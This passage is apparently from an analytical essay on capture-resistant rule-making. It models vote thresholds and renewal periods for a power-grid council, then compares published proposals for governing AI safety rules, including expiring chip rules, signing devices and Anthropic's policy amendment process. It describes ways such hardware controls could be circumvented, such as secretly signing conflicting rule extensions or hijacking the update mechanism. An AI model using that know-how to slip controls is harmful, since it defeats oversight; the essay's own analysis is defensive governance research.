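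It also has to choose how many votes decide the matter.

| Rule for the trustees' veto | Votes a captor needs to end a sound veto | Votes members need to end a captured one |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless 67 votes renew it | 34 | 34 |
| Lapses unless 51 votes renew it | 50 | 50 |
| Continues unless 51 votes end it | 51 | 51 |
| Continues unless 67 votes end it | 67 | 67 |

The two columns are the same because no one can tell a sound guardian from a captured one by counting votes. So who votes matters more. The trustees shouldn't decide whether to keep their own veto, and council members shouldn't decide whether to keep their three-year terms. The members aren't neutral either, since the producer gains if the veto ends and the station owner gains if it continues.

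Barring everyone with a financial interest would also leave few votes. If producers with 40 votes and factories with 30 had to abstain, a captor would need only 16 of the remaining 30 and could buy them fairly cheaply. The court could instead pick a panel of households by lot. Households suffer from blackouts and pay for electricity, and nobody would know in advance which ones to bribe. They would depend on engineers to explain the issues, so the trustees' critics and defenders should both be able to make their case to the panel. No grid has tried this, so it may have faults that nobody has noticed yet.

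One reason to choose five years is that the panel would then consider renewal at about the age when, according to Johnson and colleagues, companies' defenses start to look harmful.

This is a weak basis for choosing the period, because the turning point is imprecise and concerns shareholder value rather than safety. Unlike the managers of young companies, the trustees own no stake, so they might become complacent sooner. But they might also need several years to learn how the grid works.

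Simple arithmetic is probably a better guide. Suppose a captor has a 10% chance of ending a sound veto each time it comes up for renewal. With a five-year period, the veto faces three renewals before 20 years end, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.9³, or 73%. With a two-year period, it faces nine, and the chance falls to 39%. But a captured veto lasts on average half a period before it comes up for renewal. If it costs the region $10 million a year, that is $25 million with the longer period and $10 million with the shorter one. The right period therefore depends on whether losing a sound veto or keeping a captured one is more likely, and the members can revise their guess at each renewal.

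### Published proposals for changing AI safety rules

The closest published design to the grid council's procedure is Aarne and Petrie's, which ARIA commissioned. In its basic form, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change to the rules on AI chips. Each version of the rules expires after a limited time, for example three months, and the chip then locks down unless its owner installs an update. A majority of approvers can extend the current version, so that one approver can't threaten the others with a lockdown by refusing to sign.

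Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if every approver has to sign, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. The grid council has the same problem when 34 votes can block a tighter limit, but under a unanimity rule a single approver can block it. Their alternative is a supermajority vote, but they doubt that a major state would accept it without enough votes to block changes alone.

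They let the rules themselves lapse, which the grid council shouldn't do, because a grid controller has to keep working, whereas locking down AI chips is expensive but usually safe. They also suggest that a chip with expired rules could fall back on a restrictive baseline that still allows small computations. A grid could have a similar fallback, such as an 80% limit that applies if the verifier can't read the current specification.

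One weakness Aarne and Petrie identify would also affect the grid. An approver could agree to a stricter update and secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. The producer might do the same at a second control centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device that signs updates number them and refuse to sign two that conflict, though they leave the details to further research.

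Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet that lets rules only become more permissive, whereas the grid council makes tightening easier than loosening. The ratchet would protect chip owners from a captor that wanted to impose abusive restrictions on its rivals, but Aarne and Petrie consider it unreasonable in many cases, because nobody could add a restriction when new evidence showed it was needed.

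A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), notes that an update could change how the chip accepts future updates. A captor could use one such update to control all the later ones, so the grid council protects its amendment procedure as strictly as the limit itself. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a module that checks approval by comparing a digital fingerprint of the rules with the signed one, and that can require signatures from a set number of authorised people. This stops anyone from altering the file after approval, but the machine can't detect whether a government ordered the people to sign.

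*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, with a procedure for urgent changes. The head of a technical body could change the limits on AI training at once if waiting would be a security risk. After 30 days, the change would need approval from an executive council, which at first would include only the United States and China, each with a veto. This is much faster than NERC's process, but an urgent tightening would end after 30 days if either country refused to approve it. The grid council would do better to keep an urgent tightening in force until the trustees agreed to end it.

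*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a board make lower-risk, reversible decisions by simple majority and more serious, possibly irreversible ones by supermajority. It would also let any staff member start a pause, but require more senior approval for longer ones. The grid council could let an engineer lower the limit for an hour, and the operator lower it for a day, while the members organised a vote.

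AI developers' own policies are less protected from the companies that write them. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said that its board had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust could advise against a looser policy but not block it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 rewrite requires approval from both the board and the trust in one situation, when Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk that other developers already create. This is close to the consent that the grid's trustees give, and it applies where Anthropic has most reason to judge its own case generously.

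But the requirement covers decisions under the policy, while the grid's trustees also have to approve changes to the rule. Anthropic could remove the requirement by amending the policy, which it calls voluntary. It last updated the policy on May 26, 2026, about three months after the rewrite, according to its policy page.
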